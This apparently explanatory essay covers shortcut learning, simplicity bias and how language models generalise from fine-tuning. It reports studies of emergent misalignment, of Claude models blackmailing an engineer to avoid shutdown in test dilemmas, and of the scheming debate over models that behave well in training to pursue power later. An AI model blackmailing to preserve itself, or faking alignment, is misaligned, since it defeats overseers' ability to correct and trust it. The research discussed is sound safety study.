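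When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer, earlier training no longer made a difference, which supports their account of why it had mattered before. But the frozen networks still gained about 11 points from the rule-first order. Since their hidden layer could not change, recovering compressed features can't be the whole reason the order helps.

The advice to teach the rule first may not carry over to shortcuts. The one-feature rule was part of the right answer for the bugs, but the background in Waterbirds is irrelevant. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a method for problems like Waterbirds, *progressive data expansion*, which starts training on balanced data so that the network doesn't learn the shortcut early on. The bug experiment also trained learners on all eight possible inputs, so they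 could memorise the exceptions, and it did not test whether they would find a rule that works on new cases.

### How much of shortcut learning simplicity bias causes

The collage and whitening experiments are the most direct evidence that simplicity bias is a cause of shortcut learning. In both, changing the network or its features reduced reliance on the shortcut without changing the training examples. But the experiments used different measures of simplicity, and neither intervention worked in every setting or eliminated reliance on the shortcut.

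How well a shortcut predicts the label affects a network's reliance on it separately from simplicity bias, because balancing the data can greatly reduce that reliance without making the network any less biased towards simple functions. The parity experiments also show that a network may still fail to learn a difficult rule when the shortcut carries no information.

Weakening the simplicity bias doesn't identify the right feature. Most of the successful methods identify it using group labels, chosen validation examples or a person who checks edited images. Whitening uses no such information, but it helps only if the shortcut is among the features that are easiest for the last layer to use.

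## What language models generalise from fine-tuning

Developers also use fine-tuning to give language models values and rules of conduct. They train a model on examples of good answers, or reward answers that people rate highly, and hope it will behave equally well in situations the examples don't cover. But many rules fit such examples. A model that turns down requests for help with burglary may have learned to avoid harm, or to refuse anything that mentions crime.

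Two networks can do equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue from this that testing alone can't show that a model is safe. Most alignment methods shape the training data, which controls the model's internal workings only indirectly.

They also argue that the wrong rule can win even if the data single out the intended behaviour as the best solution. By the free-energy formula, a simple misaligned solution is more probable than a complex aligned one as long as

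n / ln n < Δλ / ΔL

where n is the number of examples, Δλ is the extra learning coefficient of the aligned solution, and ΔL is the amount by which its loss per example is lower. Suppose the two rules differ on one example in a thousand, and the simple rule loses one nat on each of those, so that ΔL is 0.001. If Δλ is 50, the simple rule stays ahead until there are about 671,000 examples, only 671 of which distinguish the rules.

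Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured λ for a set of human values. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer the formula as a proof of concept. They think a misaligned rule could well be the simpler one, because human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions, but the formula doesn't show that.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a model keeps its skills under distribution shift but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend. In the standard early example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in the video game CoinRun by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

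"Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in training, so they were equally predictive, and going right was presumably the more available of the two. This is also shortcut learning, but the CoinRun agent carries out the wrong plan competently, whereas a bird classifier that relies on the background just gives wrong answers.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* treats goal misgeneralisation, shortcut learning and spurious correlations as names for the same sort of problem. It suggests that this problem contributes to faults in language models such as long-winded answers and flattery.

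### Which of two features a model follows

In 2026, researchers measured these preferences in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They wrote passages that combined two features, such as language and the presence of code, and trained the model to sort passages from only two of the four combinations.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | trained as class X | held out |
| English | held out | trained as class Y |

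Either feature fits the training data perfectly. The held-out passages show which one the model follows, and in this case it followed language. The researchers repeated the test for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, with each pair matched up both ways round. For features a and b, let D(a, b) be the log-odds by which the model follows a rather than b, averaged over the two held-out combinations. They then looked for one number per feature, its *strength* s, such that

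D(a, b) ≈ s_a − s_b

A feature's strength works like a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. When the researchers left out one pair of features and fitted the strengths on the others, the stronger feature in the omitted pair won 92.4% of the time. For linear probes trained on the model's activations, the figure was 96.5%.

Language was one of the strongest features, along with spelling words with digits for letters. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) were among the weakest. In one contest, the model learned to separate emotional falsehoods from flatly worded truths. When then given a flatly worded passage about tides in which every sentence was false, it grouped the passage with the truths at odds of about 270 to 1. Making the losing feature more blatant shifted the fine-tuned model by only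 3.7 nats on average, compared with a gap of 10 to 30 nats in a decisive contest.

These were classification tasks, but the results seem to extend to behaviour. In an earlier round with 21 features, the researchers trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. For pairs of features where one clearly dominated, the behaviour always depended on the same feature as the classification.

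A feature's strength is closer to its availability than to any measure of program length. For probes, strength nearly matches how far the feature shifts the model's average activations. The match is looser for fine-tuning, so the two methods can favour different features in the same model. A single scale of strength predicts many contests, which was not guaranteed. But the strengths come from the contests themselves, so they don't explain why a feature wins.

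The scale has exceptions. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, the model learned mood, but when confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy, it learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, and about 40% of runs ended with the model giving one answer to nearly everything. People designed the experiments, but AI tools carried out much of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure.

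Adding training data that contradicted the stronger feature helped, but not always enough. When the researchers added a third combination, labelled by the weaker feature, the model got the fourth right for 69% of pairs. It consistently failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, and most of those failures involved safety-related features such as lying. Naming the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning also usually helped. In a model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning gave more weight to all the safety-related features, especially harmfulness, so some of their weakness in the small model may be due to its size.

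### Emergent misalignment

The CoinRun agent learned a rule that was too crude, but a model can also go wrong by learning one that is too broad. Betley and colleagues found that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

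The change to the weights can be very small. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect after training a single rank-one adapter, which adds the product of a column and a row of numbers to one weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The paper also reports the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

A model might learn the broad rule because it has a shorter description. "Give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice, but only about medicine", and nothing in a dataset of bad medical advice contradicts the shorter rule. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues (2026) as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. In modular addition, training replaced a table of answers with a general rule because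 the rule needed smaller weights. If broad misalignment has a similar advantage, a preference for the general rule would cause the harm.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach the narrow solution instead by varying how the learning rate changed over training, for one model and one dataset. None of their 29 schedules gave better behaviour on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. That fits the idea that the narrow solution is hard to find, although a different kind of intervention might find it.

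The rule that these models learn is not fully general, however. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled the training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they had another model score the answers for evilness. They sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of at most 20. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

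For the three advice datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the correlation. Open-endedness can't explain the same pattern with insecure code, where it was not strongly related to distance.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of format. They took two datasets that cause misalignment, one of bad medical advice and one of odd aesthetic preferences, and rewrote them as code that returned the same content. Training on the code instead of the originals reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

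Earlier researchers had found that models trained on different bad datasets changed in nearly the same internal direction, which suggested a common "misalignment direction". Li and colleagues found a shared direction only for datasets with similar formats. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, the model behaved worse.

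They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona, because a model prompted to play an evil character didn't show the relationship with distance. But a rule that weakens with distance can still be much broader than its training data, and the harmful answers did extend well beyond medicine and code.

Some of the reported effects may come from surface features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from the lengths of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the content, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of a disagreement between earlier studies to the standard test, whose results change substantially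 with longer prompts.

### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

If a narrow set of bad examples can worsen a model's behaviour broadly, a narrow set of good examples might improve it broadly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test scenarios were fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down.

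The researchers began with training examples that closely resembled the test. They had Claude respond to thousands of similar dilemmas and kept the responses in which it didn't take the unethical option. For a second version, they added instructions encouraging Claude to reason about its values as it wrote the responses, then deleted the instructions before training. In a third, quite different dataset, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each.

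| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, acceptable actions | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data built from dilemmas similar to those in the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit, whereas training on similar dilemmas had improved test results without reducing misbehaviour in the audit. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on similar dilemmas and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

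The first dataset may have had a small effect because Sonnet 4 already avoided the unethical option most of the time, so training on its own filtered responses would have taught it little. When the responses also explained the choice, the model had to predict the explanation as well as the action. A rule such as "don't blackmail people in stories about shutdowns" predicts the action but not the explanation, so it fits these responses less well. This is an inference from the results, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

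The subject matter of the advice data can't fully explain why training on it reduced misbehaviour. Claude wrote each response and then rewrote it to match its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

The original problem looks like a shortcut in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without software tools, whereas the test scenarios required the model to act through tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in this unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the training conversations sped up improvement on the test,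 even though the conversations never required the tools.

Training on documents also helped. Before a model had learned to act as an assistant, the researchers trained it on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced its later blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In smaller-scale runs, the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning.

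The clearest evidence that examples alone don't determine the rule a model learns comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents that discussed different specifications of good conduct, then gave them all the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. As in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments with grammatical rules, what a model had learned earlier affected which rule it adopted when several fit the examples.

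Fixes for specific faults can also generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems search for training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience at the same company, not a measured rate. It is compatible with the successes of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets and found that the most obvious one did little.

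Training on good behaviour may therefore generalise less readily than training on bad behaviour, but the experiments don't compare the two fairly. Researchers report emergent misalignment when fine-tuning makes some of a model's answers to general questions bad. Developers want good behaviour in every situation, including ones designed to elicit bad behaviour, so a partial change meets only the first standard.

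### Whether training favours simple goals

A longer-running dispute concerns future models that understand their own training and pursue goals of their own. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued that simplicity bias could favour a deceptive model. Suppose training finds the simplest model that scores perfectly, whatever route it takes. One model could score perfectly because it contains a full description of what its developers want. Another could score perfectly with an arbitrary simple goal, because it works out that behaving well during training will give it more chance to pursue that goal later. The second model needs a shorter description of its goal.

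The argument's weak point is its assumption that the intended goal takes a long description. Describing human values from scratch might take millions of bits, but if the model already has a concept of what its developers want, the description only needs to point to it. Picking out one concept from a million takes about 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. Joe Carlsmith made a related point in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs* and doubted that goals would differ much in simplicity.

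Carlsmith gave more weight to a *counting argument*. Many possible goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training to gain power later, and far fewer would make it behave well for the intended reason. Without knowing more about which goals training tends to produce, we should take seriously the chance that a model's goals will come from the larger group. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed AI trained with standard methods, and capable of behaving well to gain power later, would do so.

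Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that counting possible goals gives no evidence about what training finds. The same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise, because the functions that fit the training data but fail on new data vastly outnumber those that fit both. Networks trained on simple targets still generalise well, because their prior favours some functions far more than others. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a trained network has a separate component that stores a goal.

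Their reply defeats any argument that counts all goals equally, but not one that weights each goal by how readily training produces it, as Hubinger tries to do using simplicity. The conclusion of such an argument depends entirely on how readily training produces each goal, which nobody has measured. Sampling random parameters, as Mingard and colleagues did for small networks, wouldn't help, because a language model with random parameters has no goals.

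The fine-tuning experiments support the premise that training data don't determine which rule a model learns, and that the choice among rules follows regular preferences which may not match the developers' intentions. In a small model, the feature-strength results even show preferences that run against honesty. However, the strong features in those experiments were ones that stood out in the text. A goal such as "gain power" doesn't stand out in that way, so we can't infer from those rankings whether training would favour it.

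Hubinger's argument also assumes that the route training takes doesn't matter. The models in *Model Spec Midtraining* count somewhat against this, because the same final examples led to different values. But they aren't decisive, because the models' overall training data differed in content, not just order. The cases where equally strong features competed are a more direct counterexample, because training on the same data could favour different features.

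The evidence is mixed on how hard it is to point a model to the intended goal. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that could recall more of the constitution also behaved better, which suggests that a model can connect its behaviour to a concept it has learned from documents. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can evidently know the description of a character without adopting it.

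None of these experiments tests whether a model would behave well in training to protect a different goal. The CoinRun agent had no concept of being in training, and models with emergent misalignment give their harmful answers openly. A model that behaved well only while it thought it was being tested could score zero on the blackmail scenarios, so a low score is weak evidence against this kind of deception. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.
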